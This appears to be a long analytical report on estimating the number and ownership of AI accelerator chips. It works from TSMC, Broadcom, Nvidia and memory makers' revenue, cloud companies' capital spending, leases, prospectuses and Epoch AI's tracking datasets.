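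TSMC's accelerator revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $10 billion if accelerators kept their 2025 share of high-performance revenue, about 31%. It was nearly $20 billion if accelerators accounted for all the growth in high-performance revenue since the average quarter of 2025. The truth is probably closer to the higher figure, because TSMC attributes its growth to AI and describes consumer demand as weak. But some of the AI growth is in CPUs, and TSMC publishes nothing that would show how much.

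### Higher revenue without more chips

TSMC's revenue grew much faster than its output in 2025. Its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) gives shipments of 15.0 million wafers, up 16% from 12.9 million in 2024, while revenue rose 36% in dollars. Revenue per wafer therefore rose about 17%, from roughly $6,950 to $8,120.

Price increases explain only part of this. TSMC also sold more of its expensive products, with processes of 7 nanometers and below growing from 69% to 74% of its wafer revenue. Separating the two effects would require shipment or price data for each process, which TSMC's quarterly figures don't include.

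Exchange rates also distort revenue as a measure of output. TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose by 50.9% in New Taiwan dollars but 41.2% in US dollars. The company reports monthly revenue in New Taiwan dollars and gives forecasts in US dollars, so comparing the two without adjusting for the change in exchange rates would make the quarter look about 7% better than it was.

Wei said in July that TSMC does not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because its customers could not survive it. The distortion is likely to be moderate in any one year, but it accumulates.

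TSMC has released at least one measure of AI volume. In May 2026 it projected that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 82% a year, according to Reuters, cited in TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. The projection is hard to convert into a chip count because the reports don't give the number of wafers for 2022. It also covers demand rather than supply, and Wei said in July that the gap between the two was very big. Even an actual wafer count would not give the number of chips, because fewer large chips fit on each wafer.

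### From Broadcom's revenue to a count of TPUs

For Google's TPU, the best starting point is Broadcom's revenue. Google designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom does the detailed physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Google doesn't disclose how many it buys. Epoch AI estimates the number in three steps, which are easiest to follow for Broadcom's fiscal 2024:

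1. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue, which includes networking chips. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up roughly 65% to 70% of such revenue, or about $8 billion to $8.5 billion.
2. Broadcom's two main customers for custom accelerators were Google and Meta. Meta disclosed spending about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. Subtracting this leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.
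3. Dividing that amount by the average price of a TPU gives the number of chips.

No price list exists for the last step, so Epoch AI models the price from the cost of production. It adds up the cost of the processor die, the high-bandwidth memory (fast memory mounted next to the processor), TSMC's packaging, and smaller items such as power delivery and testing. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

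At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce sells for $2,500. The model gives these figures for recent TPUs:

| TPU version | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

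In fiscal 2024 Google mainly bought the v5e, a small chip for running models, and the v5p, a larger one for training them. If it spent $7.25 billion, split evenly between the two, it would have received about 1.34 million v5e and 0.6 million v5p chips, or 1.95 million in total. Epoch AI estimates the actual split for each quarter and runs the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to get a median and a 90% confidence interval.

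### The weakest step in the TPU estimate

The split between TPU versions is the weakest input. Google's $7.25 billion would have bought 2.7 million chips if spent entirely on the v5e, but only 1.2 million if spent entirely on the v5p. Neither extreme is realistic, but Google and the press say little about the split, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with TPU experts and analysts.

The other inputs matter less:

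- Using 65% instead of 70% for custom accelerators lowers Google's estimated spending by about 8%.
- Leaving out the subtraction for Meta altogether would raise it by about 14%. The subtraction is slightly off in any case, because Meta's figure covers the calendar year and Broadcom's fiscal year ends about two months earlier.
- A margin of 50% instead of 60% would mean 25% more chips, and a margin of 65% would mean 12.5% fewer.

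The evidence on Broadcom's margins for custom chips is indirect. In early 2024 its chief executive, Hock Tan, said they could be similar to the company's overall margin, then around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom consistently described them as lower than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Tan firmly rejected an analyst's suggestion of 45% to 50%. Epoch AI estimates about 60%.

An error in the split between versions distorts an estimate of computing power less than it distorts a count of chips. The v5p costs more than the v5e but is also faster, so overestimating its share lowers the estimated number of chips and raises their estimated average speed. These errors offset each other less between generations, since newer chips usually provide more speed for the money.

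Subtraction works less well for later years. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in fiscal 2025, of which custom accelerators would be $13 billion at a 65% share. Epoch AI estimates Google's part at $12 billion to $13 billion by assuming that Google's TPU spending grew in line with its capital expenditure. An estimate that Google accounts for about 90% of custom accelerator revenue gives roughly $12 billion, and other analysts' models range from $11 billion to $13 billion. These estimates agree well, but they may not be independent. For 2026, the bank HSBC expects Google's share to fall to 78% as Broadcom takes on more customers, which makes the share more important and harder to estimate.

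Analysts also disagree about the price of the newest chip. One semiconductor research firm agrees closely with Epoch AI on the v5e, v5p and v6e but puts the v7 at $8,000, compared with Epoch's $12,000. The news site The Information also reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000. Each billion dollars buys 125,000 chips at $8,000 and about 83,000 at $12,000. Because the v7 only went into large-scale production in 2026, this disagreement affects estimates of the present stock much more than the 2024 estimate.

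### AMD's combined figure

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, reports its AI accelerators together with its ordinary server processors in one data-center segment. Epoch AI estimates AMD's AI chip sales from revenue and executives' remarks, much as it does for Nvidia, but first has to estimate how much of the segment's revenue comes from AI chips. Raising the assumed AI share from 40% to 50% increases the estimated number of chips by 25%.

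TSMC's accounts don't separate server CPUs from AI accelerators, because TSMC counts both as high-performance computing. Their sales may be getting harder to tell apart. Wei said that AI agents are reviving demand for CPUs in data centers, so growth in AMD's data-center revenue could come from either product.

### Comparing Nvidia with its foundry

Nvidia's data-center revenue has grown in step with TSMC's high-performance revenue. The table compares each Nvidia quarter with the TSMC quarter that ended about a month earlier, and with the TSMC quarter before that.

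| Nvidia quarter ending | Nvidia data-center revenue | Multiple of TSMC's high-performance revenue, nearest quarter | Multiple, one quarter earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $75.2 billion | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| July 2026 | $89.0 billion | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| October 2026 | $107.6 billion | 3.4 | 4.1 |

This is decent evidence that Nvidia's reported growth reflects real hardware. If Nvidia had been booking sales of chips that nobody made, its revenue would probably have diverged from its foundry's.

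The comparison can't show how long after TSMC Nvidia records revenue from the same chip. TSMC is paid for manufacturing before Nvidia sells the finished product, and other companies may package and assemble it in between. With revenue growing by about 20% a quarter at both companies, a short lag and a long one would both produce a steady ratio between their revenues. The lag would become visible if growth slowed, since TSMC's revenue should then level off first. Until then, an analyst who infers Nvidia's current sales from TSMC's revenue and gets the lag wrong by a quarter will be off by about 20%.

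A rougher check compares revenue levels. Nvidia's compute revenue was about $163 billion in fiscal 2026, and Broadcom's custom accelerators brought in about $13 billion, for a total of about $176 billion. TSMC's accelerator revenue was $21 billion to $23 billion, or 12 to 13 cents for every dollar the two sellers took in.

TSMC's 12% to 13% share is consistent with estimated production costs. A Blackwell B200 costs an estimated $6,400 to produce, including $1,900 to $3,800 for its 192 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. The remaining $2,600 to $4,500, which covers TSMC's work and some smaller items, is 6% to 14% of the $33,000 to $42,000 that Nvidia receives per GPU. TSMC's share should be toward the top of this range because its accelerator figure includes chips for AMD and Amazon that are missing from the sellers' total, and because some chips it made in 2025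 were sold later.

This check is too imprecise to correct a chip count. Estimates of the cost of TSMC's work on a Blackwell vary by a factor of about 1.7, while estimates of the chip's selling price vary by a factor of less than 1.3. Counting chips from TSMC's revenue would therefore be less accurate than counting them from Nvidia's. TSMC's accounts are mainly useful for confirming Nvidia's revenue, which auditors already check, and do little to narrow the uncertainty about price.

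### Chips with no seller

TSMC's reports are more useful for chips that never appear as a sale in their designer's accounts. Amazon owns Annapurna Labs, which designs its Trainium accelerators, so there is no equivalent of Broadcom's revenue from Google's TPU. Amazon also pays the outside design firms Marvell and Alchip, but they reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU.

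In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast production of about 1.1 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips that year. It based this on estimates of how TSMC would allocate its advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. A year later, Amazon said it had more than 1.4 million in total. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 300,000 were delivered in 2024, so the forecast was about right, although chips are packaged some time before they are delivered.

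TSMC doesn't publish these allocations, so analysts have to piece them together. Its investment plans group advanced packaging with testing, mask making and other items, which together make up 10% to 20% of a $60 billion to $64 billion budget. When a Goldman Sachs analyst suggested in July that TSMC report packaging separately, Wei said he couldn't be specific because the money moves to wherever the bottleneck is.

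Chips that TSMC has delivered may also sit unused. Wei said TSMC checks on the construction, location and server racks of AI data centers to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. TSMC may therefore know a good deal about when chips start running, but it doesn't publish what it learns.

### Memory makers' revenue

In principle, analysts could also use revenue from high-bandwidth memory to estimate how many AI chips are made. Almost every leading AI chip uses this memory, and only a few companies make it, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Analysts would divide these companies' revenue from the memory by its price per gigabyte, then by the number of gigabytes in each chip.

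The number of AI chips estimated from sales of high-bandwidth memory depends heavily on the memory's price. If each chip has 192 gigabytes, $10 billion buys enough memory for about 5.2 million chips at $10 per gigabyte, 3.5 million at $15, and 2.6 million at $20. Memory makers' overall results also include memory for phones and PCs, so an analyst first needs a separate figure for high-bandwidth memory.

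Recent results are especially hard to use because memory prices have risen so much. In October 2026 Samsung forecast a quarterly operating profit of more than 100 trillion won, nearly nine times that of a year earlier, on strong memory sales. Its output can't have grown anywhere near as fast. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. If unit costs stay the same, a rise in gross margin from 60% to 86% means prices have nearly tripled, so revenue would nearly triple even if the company sold no more memory.

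Higher memory prices also affect the TPU estimate because they raise the production cost of each chip, and Broadcom would probably pass at least some of the increase on to Google. An analyst who uses old memory prices would then underestimate the price of a TPU and so count too many of them.

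## What cloud companies' capital spending shows and hides

Chip makers' accounts seldom identify buyers, but the largest buyers report their own capital expenditure (capex), the money a company spends on long-lasting assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Capex is a worse basis than Nvidia's revenue for estimating chip numbers because much of it pays for other things. However, it links the spending to a particular owner, so an analyst doesn't have to guess who a chip maker's "Customer A" is.

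### What five companies plan to spend

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle own around 60% of all Nvidia AI compute. The table combines Epoch AI's 2025 figures with the spending plans that Fitzgerald (2026) compiled in *Follow the CAPEX* after the third-quarter reports. Alphabet's 2025 figure comes from IEEE ComSoc's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars*, and Oracle's current plan comes from ChannelNews' *Oracle : croissance de 30% au premier trimestre*.

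| | 2025 | Plan for 2026, early in the year | Latest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | above $110 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Microsoft | about $110 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Oracle | about $35 billion (year to November) | | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) |

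Amazon's entry for 2025 is a lower bound based on Microsoft's spending of about $110 billion, because Epoch AI says only that Amazon spends more than any other hyperscaler.

The first four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. They have also raised their plans during the year, so an estimate of their 2026 spending based on the January plans would be about 12% below the middle of the current range.

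The companies have given few figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion for the four is likely, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for the hyperscalers. At its October investor day, Oracle (2026) forecast that its capex would peak in the fiscal years ending in May 2027 and May 2028, then fall.

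### From Microsoft's spending to a number of chips

Microsoft is the simplest company to analyze because it relies mainly on Nvidia for AI chips and gives a rough breakdown of its spending.

1. **Total.** Microsoft's capex in the quarter to September 2026 was $45.2 billion.
2. **Servers.** Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said around three-quarters went on "short-lived assets", according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). This category covers servers and other equipment that a company replaces every few years. It comes to $33.9 billion.
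3. **Accelerators.** Microsoft doesn't publish this share, so an analyst needs a low and a high guess. If every short-lived dollar bought AI servers, and GPUs made up 72% of a server's cost as in the eight-GPU server described earlier, GPUs took $24.4 billion. The low guess comes from 2025. Epoch AI's rough model of Microsoft's capex implies that the company accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's data-center revenue that year, or $35 billion. After removing networking, GPUs took about 27% of Microsoft's capex. The same share of the latest quarter is $12.2 billion.
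4. **Price.** At $38,000 to $49,000 per GPU, Epoch AI's range for Blackwell chips in GB300 systems, Microsoft bought between 250,000 and 640,000 GPUs.

The high figure is 2.6 times the low one, even though the starting total is exact. Most of the spread comes from step 3, which alone doubles the result. The price range adds less than 30%. The ranges for Nvidia's chip sales were much narrower.

Nvidia's hyperscale revenue suggests the low end is closer. It was $60.1 billion in the quarter to October 2026. If that category covers only the five companies, it equals about 25% of what they spent in their latest quarters. Microsoft's share should be somewhat above that average, since Amazon and Alphabet spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon also builds warehouses.

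A few corrections would move the estimate a little. Microsoft buys AMD accelerators too, and some of its money now goes to Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. Large buyers also get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, they get more chips per dollar than the average price implies, by a factor of:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

Epoch AI assumes *h* is one half and *d* is 5% to 10%, which gives 3% to 6% more chips. That increase is negligible compared with the uncertainty in step 3.

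### Alphabet's split

Alphabet is more specific about its spending, but its figures are harder to use. In the third quarter, its total capex was $51.4 billion, and about 65% of its technical infrastructure investment went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. In July, according to S&P Global (2026), it had assigned around 60% of planned spending to servers and 40% to data centers and networking. Because the third-quarter split groups networking with servers and the July split groups it with data centers, they don't show whether the server share rose or fell.

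The larger problem is that Alphabet buys both Nvidia GPUs and its own TPUs. At the prices analysts assume, a billion dollars buys roughly three to six times as many H100e when spent on the latest TPUs as when spent on GB300 GPUs. Analysts can't make a useful estimate of Alphabet's computing power from its server spending without knowing how it divides its chip budget.

Alphabet has also begun selling TPU systems to other companies. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as saying that buying inventory for those sales reduced its free cash flow, the cash left after investments. Chips held for resale count as inventory, not capex, but they appear in Broadcom's revenue like any other TPU. According to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), Alphabet expects only a small part of the revenue from these sales in 2026 and much more in 2027. Analysts will soon no longer be able to assume that Google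 owns every TPU Broadcom has sold to it.

### Oracle's GPU count as a test

Oracle is a rare case where spending can be compared with a disclosed number of GPUs. In September Oracle (2026) announced that it had delivered more than 300,000 GPUs to its AI cloud customers since its fiscal year ended in May, along with 850 megawatts of data-center capacity. ServerNews' *Oracle поставила более 300 тыс. GPU* reports that Oracle's capital spending for the quarter was $28.5 billion.

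Oracle leases its buildings and has told analysts that the "vast majority" of its capex goes to equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a GB200 rack, including networking, usually costs less than $50,000 per GPU. Dividing $28.5 billion by $50,000 gives 570,000 GPUs, nearly twice what Oracle said it delivered.

Oracle may pay for equipment some time before it hands the capacity to a customer, so a single quarter could mislead, but the mismatch between spending and deliveries is larger over five quarters. ServerNews reports that the quarter's deliveries equaled 73% of those in the previous fiscal year. If that percentage refers to GPUs, Oracle delivered about 410,000 that year. Stan (2026), in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more*, puts its capex for the year at $55.7 billion. On that reading, Oracle spent $84.2 billion over the five quarters and delivered about 710,000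 GPUs, or $118,000 per GPU.

Some of the money presumably went to ordinary servers and storage, and some to GPUs that don't yet have a building to house them, but outsiders can't tell how much went to each. If these uninstalled GPUs account for a large part of the gap, Oracle's compute stock is well above what its customers are using.

Oracle probably counts each Blackwell package as one GPU, whereas Nvidia's chief executive counted each package as two when he gave a count of Blackwell GPUs. Oracle's 850 megawatts work out at 2.8 kilowatts per GPU. That is reasonable for a whole package, since Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell and its share of the server use 2.1 to 2.3 kilowatts before cooling. If Oracle had counted the two dies in each package separately, each package would need 5.7 kilowatts.

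### Leases

Accounting rules treat a finance lease much like a purchase. The tenant records the asset and a matching debt, even though it pays over many years. Some capital spending figures include these leases and others don't.

Microsoft's $45.2 billion in capital spending includes finance leases. Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026) reports $39.4 billion in cash payments for property and equipment. The post is unsigned, but The Straits Times, citing Microsoft's press release, gives $39 billion. The difference matters most for growth. Capital spending including leases rose about 30% from a year earlier, while cash payments rose 103%, because Microsoft relied much more on finance leases in 2025. An analyst who uses the cash figure would think Microsoft had doubled its purchases.

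Total capex also depends on what is counted. Fitzgerald puts the four largest spenders' capex for the first nine months of 2026 at over $515 billion. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026) gives $496.7 billion, counting only purchases of property and equipment. Microsoft accounts for about $12 billion of the difference.

Ordinary rental contracts, called operating leases, don't count as capex under either measure. This makes companies hard to compare, because Oracle's capex includes few buildings, while more than a third of Alphabet's infrastructure spending goes to data centers.

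Leases that haven't started don't appear in capex or on the balance sheet, but companies must disclose them. Alphabet had $152 billion of such leases and other obligations at the end of September. Oracle had $261 billion at the end of February, nearly all for data centers, with terms of 15 to 19 years, according to Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026).

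These commitments help forecast where chips will go, but they are less firm than they look. 聯合新聞網's *AI燒錢有盡頭？* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Oracle sent a force majeure notice over a data-center campus in New Mexico. The notice could let Oracle delay payments if the campus doesn't open in 2028 as planned. Oracle still says it will add 7 gigawatts by May 2028. At 864 H100e per megawatt, the ratio Epoch AI estimates for a large Blackwell site, 7 gigawatts would support about 6 million H100e, and more if newer chips provide more computing power per watt.

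### Data centers in separate companies

A company can also keep a data center out of its capex by having a separate company build and own it. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is a venture with the investment firm Blue Owl, and Meta has a similar project in Texas. Fitzgerald reports that Meta owns 20% of both and will pay 20% of their expected $41 billion cost, or $8.2 billion. Meta will rent the sites, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. Other investors cover the remaining $32.8 billion, which never counts as Meta's capex. Fitzgerald doesn't know whether Meta's 20% will count.

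The effect on a chip count depends on what the venture owns. If it owns only the buildings and power equipment, Meta still buys the chips and reports the cost. Meta's capex would then include less spending on buildings than before, so applying last year's server share would understate its chip purchases. If a venture also owns the chips, they drop out of the tenant's capex, and an analyst would have to find them in the accounts of a private company that may not publish any.

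Deciding who owns the computing power also takes judgment. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, the data center in Memphis that the AI developer xAI runs, and Epoch AI assigns all of it to xAI for simplicity. That is good enough for an estimate, but two governments agreeing on a limit would need a rule for chips that belong partly to a fund with investors from several countries.

### Counting the landlord's chips twice

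The large cloud companies also rent computing power from each other and from smaller firms called neoclouds, which mainly rent out AI chips. Adding up all these companies' spending can count the same chips more than once.

Suppose a neocloud buys 100,000 GPUs for $4 billion and leases them to Microsoft under a finance lease. The neocloud reports $4 billion of capex, and Microsoft also records $4 billion, although it bought nothing. An analyst who converts both figures into chips counts 200,000 GPUs. If Microsoft rents the GPUs to OpenAI, a list of the compute each company uses would include them a third time.

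Microsoft's latest results suggest that its capex includes other companies' facilities. It spent $4.8 billion less than it had forecast for the quarter, and its head of investor relations blamed late "third-party capacity deliveries", as CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports. Late deliveries by third parties can reduce Microsoft's capex only if Microsoft counts their capacity as its own investment. Microsoft doesn't say whether that capacity includes chips or just buildings.

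The chain of companies between a data center's owner and the user of its chips can be long. At Stargate Abilene, a large campus in Texas, the developer Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is on both sides of the market. Its AI business is an Oracle customer, while Alphabet's management discussed using SpaceX's capacity to serve Alphabet's cloud customers. Nvidia rents computing power from Oracle, probably including power from chips it sold to Oracle.

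Starting from the chip sellers avoids double counting, because Nvidia records the sale of each chip only once, however many companies later rent it. An analyst can then assign each chip to one owner and use capex to check whether that owner could have paid for it. Epoch AI did this for Meta. When it held Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue at the 2024 level of 11%, Nvidia's part of Meta's capex appeared to fall in 2025, which seemed wrong during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. Capex can correct an estimate by a couple of percentage points, but it couldn't have produced the estimate alone.

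### Who pays, and when

Customers now pay for some of Oracle's equipment in advance. According to ServerNews, prepayments covered about $11.4 billion, or 40%, of its $28.5 billion capital spending in the quarter to August. Oracle still owns the chips, so the prepayments don't distort a count of chips by owner. But an analyst who uses Oracle's borrowing or cash flow to estimate how much it can buy would get a misleading answer.

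Hardware that customers supply has the opposite effect. Oracle says it expects customer-provided hardware to reduce its cash needs over the next few years. Those chips run in Oracle's data centers but don't count as Oracle's capital spending, so that spending could fall after 2028 while the number of chips Oracle runs keeps rising. The customer that owns them may be an unlisted AI developer that publishes no accounts.

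Companies also commit money to suppliers long before delivery. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's figure of $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capex for 2026. The total covers technical infrastructure, inventory and energy over several years, and Alphabet's remarks don't give the share for chips.

### Prices and places

Part of the growth in capex comes from higher prices. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* links rising prices for PCs and game consoles to a memory shortage caused by AI, and the same shortage raises the cost of servers. If equipment prices rose 10% in a year when capex grew 84%, the volume of equipment would have grown only 67%. If Nvidia raises its prices too, the companies' planned spending for 2027 will cover fewer chips than it would at today's prices.

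Capex doesn't show where the chips are, either. Microsoft added 24 data centers on five continents in the third quarter, after 31 in the quarter before, according to *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). All of them add to US-aligned compute, but an inspector looking for the chips would need a list of sites, which the quarterly capex figure doesn't provide.

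### What prospectuses add

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, that describes the business in detail. The neocloud CoreWeave filed one in March 2025 that included its GPU count at the end of each year, which the larger cloud companies don't provide.

| End of year | GPUs | Power capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 megawatts |
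| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 megawatts |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 megawatts |

CoreWeave's quarterly reports for 2025 gave its power capacity, which reached 850 megawatts by December, but no GPU counts. Epoch AI estimates the number of GPUs using earlier figures. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all Hoppers, and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU including its share of the server and other equipment. A Blackwell needs roughly 2,100 to 2,300 watts, so the 490 megawatts that CoreWeave added in 2025 could power 333,000 Hoppers but only 217,000 of the Blackwells that use the most power. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix as Nvidia's other customers outside China, and estimates that it added about 247,000 GPUs, bringing its fleet to 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e.

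Two checks support the figure. At assumed rents of $2 an hour for a Hopper and $3 for a Blackwell, with 80% of the fleet in use, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. Multiplying CoreWeave's power figure by Abilene's ratio of computing power to electricity gives 734,000 H100e. Both checks rest on assumptions about rents or chip mix, and an error in CoreWeave's own power figure would also affect the second. The estimate is still far less uncertain than the one for Microsoft, because CoreWeave does little besides renting out AI chips and has published physical quantities.

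The largest recent addition is SpaceX, which went public in June 2026. Before then, estimates of xAI's chips depended on outside evidence about its data centers. Epoch AI used such evidence to estimate that xAI had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, with the 2027 money going to its Colossus data centers. The 2027 plan is larger than Amazon's for 2026. The 2026 figure presumably includes rockets and satellites, so dividing it by a chip price would not give a reliable chip count.

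Some companies disclose compute figures outside a prospectus. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100e of training capacity at the end of September 2025, but did not explain how it converted its chips into that unit.

### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

The disclosure gap between the US and China is smaller for companies that buy chips than for those that design them. Alibaba, listed in New York and Hong Kong, and Tencent, listed in Hong Kong, both publish their capital expenditure, as Meta does. Tencent reported capex of 76.8 billion yuan for 2024, about $10.7 billion at the time. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Amazon spent more than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, although not all of it on AI.

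ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and founded TikTok, is unlisted and doesn't have to publish its capital spending. Outsiders depend on press reports of its plans, which they can't check against audited accounts. American companies can be just as closed. Investors are the only outsiders with a right to see the accounts of a private AI developer, and this was true of xAI until SpaceX went public.

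Estimating chip purchases from capex is also harder for Chinese companies than for Microsoft. Step 4 requires a chip price, which depends on whether the company bought Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, Huawei's Ascend chips or something else. Epoch AI assigns all Ascend chips to Chinese companies as a group because it has no estimates for individual customers.

Chinese companies' capital spending can also miss the chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI lists ByteDance among Oracle's AI cloud customers, and Oracle reportedly serves its Chinese customers from data centers outside China. The chips in those data centers are part of Oracle's capex. Even if ByteDance published its accounts, the rent would most likely be an operating cost, so its capex would leave those chips out.

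## Independent trackers and how far their counts can be trusted

Epoch AI publishes a free running count of the world's AI chips, and research firms such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia sell more detailed figures. Comparing their counts is a weaker check than it seems, because the trackers use many of the same price estimates and company remarks.

### Four linked datasets

Epoch AI released its chip sales data on January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Datasets on the chips' owners and users followed in April and July. A separate dataset tracks individual large data centers.

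| Dataset | What it measures | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chips sold or delivered, by model and quarter | Company revenue, analysts' prices, unit disclosures |
| Chip owners | Which companies hold those chips | The sales estimates, analysts' figures for each buyer, capital spending |
| Chip users | Compute used by five leading AI developers | Developers' power figures, filings, analysts' estimates |
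| Data centers | Computing power at each large site over time | Satellite images, company statements |

The next two datasets rely on the sales estimates, so errors in those estimates carry over. Epoch AI estimates how many Nvidia chips Microsoft has by multiplying its estimate of Nvidia's sales by Microsoft's estimated share. For OpenAI, it starts from the company's power capacity in megawatts and assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year match the mix Nvidia sold. If Epoch AI assigns too much of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper, it will also underestimate OpenAI's computing power, because a Hopper does less work per watt than a Blackwell.

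The data-center estimates depend much less on chip prices, but they are rough. Epoch AI generally gives its estimate for a site an 80% interval of a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The sites it tracks hold less than half of the world's AI compute.

Where the datasets overlap, they offer a loose check on each other. Epoch AI's ownership model implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that the Abilene campus had about 250,000 H100e installed by September. Half of Oracle's purchases could plausibly have gone to its largest site. The Abilene estimate would also be plausible if Oracle had bought 400,000 or 700,000, so this check would catch only a large error.

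### How large the stock is

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the first release put all AI chips sold by then at more than 15 million H100e. Together they would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average power consumption. Data centers need roughly twice as much power as the chips alone, because servers, networking and the building also use electricity.

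At the time, the Nvidia figures ran only to October 2025. Epoch AI has since estimated sales through the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents, more than half of them sold in 2025.

The stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's findings. The interval for the doubling time was six to eight months. This uncertainty compounds in projections. Over two years, the low rate gives about 7-fold growth and the high rate about 17-fold.

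In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July.

Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, assuming that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. That implies about 4 million were sold in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales have since grown 2.5-fold a year, the stock reached roughly 39 million H100e by the end of September 2026, with about 8 million sold in the third quarter.

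The 8 million H100e figure extrapolates a trend and includes no new counts, but it is consistent with the most recent estimate for one supplier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's third-quarter TPU shipments at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e. That would be a quarter of the total, a reasonable share for the largest supplier after Nvidia.

### Dividing the chips among owners

Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign to an owner through 2025, because neither company had sold them in quantity. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign, because Nvidia says that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-center revenue but doesn't say how much each one buys. Epoch AI takes the individual shares from financial analysts and market researchers.

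Bloomberg's analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Alphabet for 5.6%. Omdia estimated how many Nvidia chips each company bought in 2024, including 485,000 by Microsoft and 224,000 by Meta. To compare the two sets of estimates, Epoch AI scaled Omdia's numbers so that the five buyers together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue. This put Microsoft's share at 18%, close to Bloomberg's 19%. Because the scaling fixes the buyers' combined share, the comparison can only test the proportions between the companies.

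Epoch AI averaged the estimates and divided by 88%, the usual share of Nvidia's 2024 revenue that came from data centers. It then adjusted the 2025 shares to fit Nvidia's remarks and the buyers' capital spending.

| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
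| Oracle | roughly 5% | 7–8% |

The 2025 column is less certain because Epoch AI had no newer analyst estimates. Nvidia said its top five customers made up a little over 50% of data-center revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, so Epoch AI scaled all five shares down to total 53%.

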